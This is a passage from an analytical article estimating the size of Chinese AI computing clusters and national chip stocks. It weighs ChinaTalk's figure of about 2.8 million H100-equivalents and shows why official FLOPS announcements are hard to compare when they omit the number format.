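These clusters may also differ in whether a single network connects all their chips. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data center, whether or not a network joins them. Sugon says that a single high-speed network connects its 100,000 cards. VNET's 160,000 chips and DeepSeek's could each be several separate clusters. If a cluster means chips on one network, Sugon's may be the largest Chinese cluster running today.

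### How much the public data miss

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in data centers abroad, leaving 1.8 million in China. VNET's campus, Horinger and Zhangbei together have 236,000, or 13% of the total in China. The rest are at sites that are smaller, less well documented or unknown, so a site larger than DeepSeek's could be missing from the table. Huawei, for example, has another campus at Wuhu with a building similar to those at Horinger.

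The national estimate is rough. ChinaTalk got 2.8 million by adding up chips, and a separate estimate based on the compute Chinese models require gave nearly the same result. Even so, its author would be "shocked" if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten. The biggest unknowns are smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of one news story about an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

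Official figures often leave out the number format, which makes the comparison uncertain. 央视新闻 reported that China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That equals 1.1 million H100s if the operations are 8-bit and 2.2 million if they are 16-bit. DeepSeek's cluster would add 6.7% to the total in the first case and 3.6% in the second.

Local announcements have the same problem. Shenzhen's figure of 11,000 PFLOPS for 10,000 Huawei 910C chips works out to 1.1 PFLOPS per chip, which matches neither the chip's BF16 peak of about 0.8 PFLOPS nor its 8-bit peak of about 1.5. The city may have counted only part of the system or used another chip's rating, but we can't tell which from the published figure.

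Researchers can fill some of these gaps with satellite images, but these show the cooling equipment, not the hardware it cools. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public records to collect data on more than 500 systems worldwide, but this method can't find a cluster that nobody has mentioned. Chinese companies have had good reason to stay quiet about restricted Nvidia chips, so the public record probably undercounts them more than Huawei chips.
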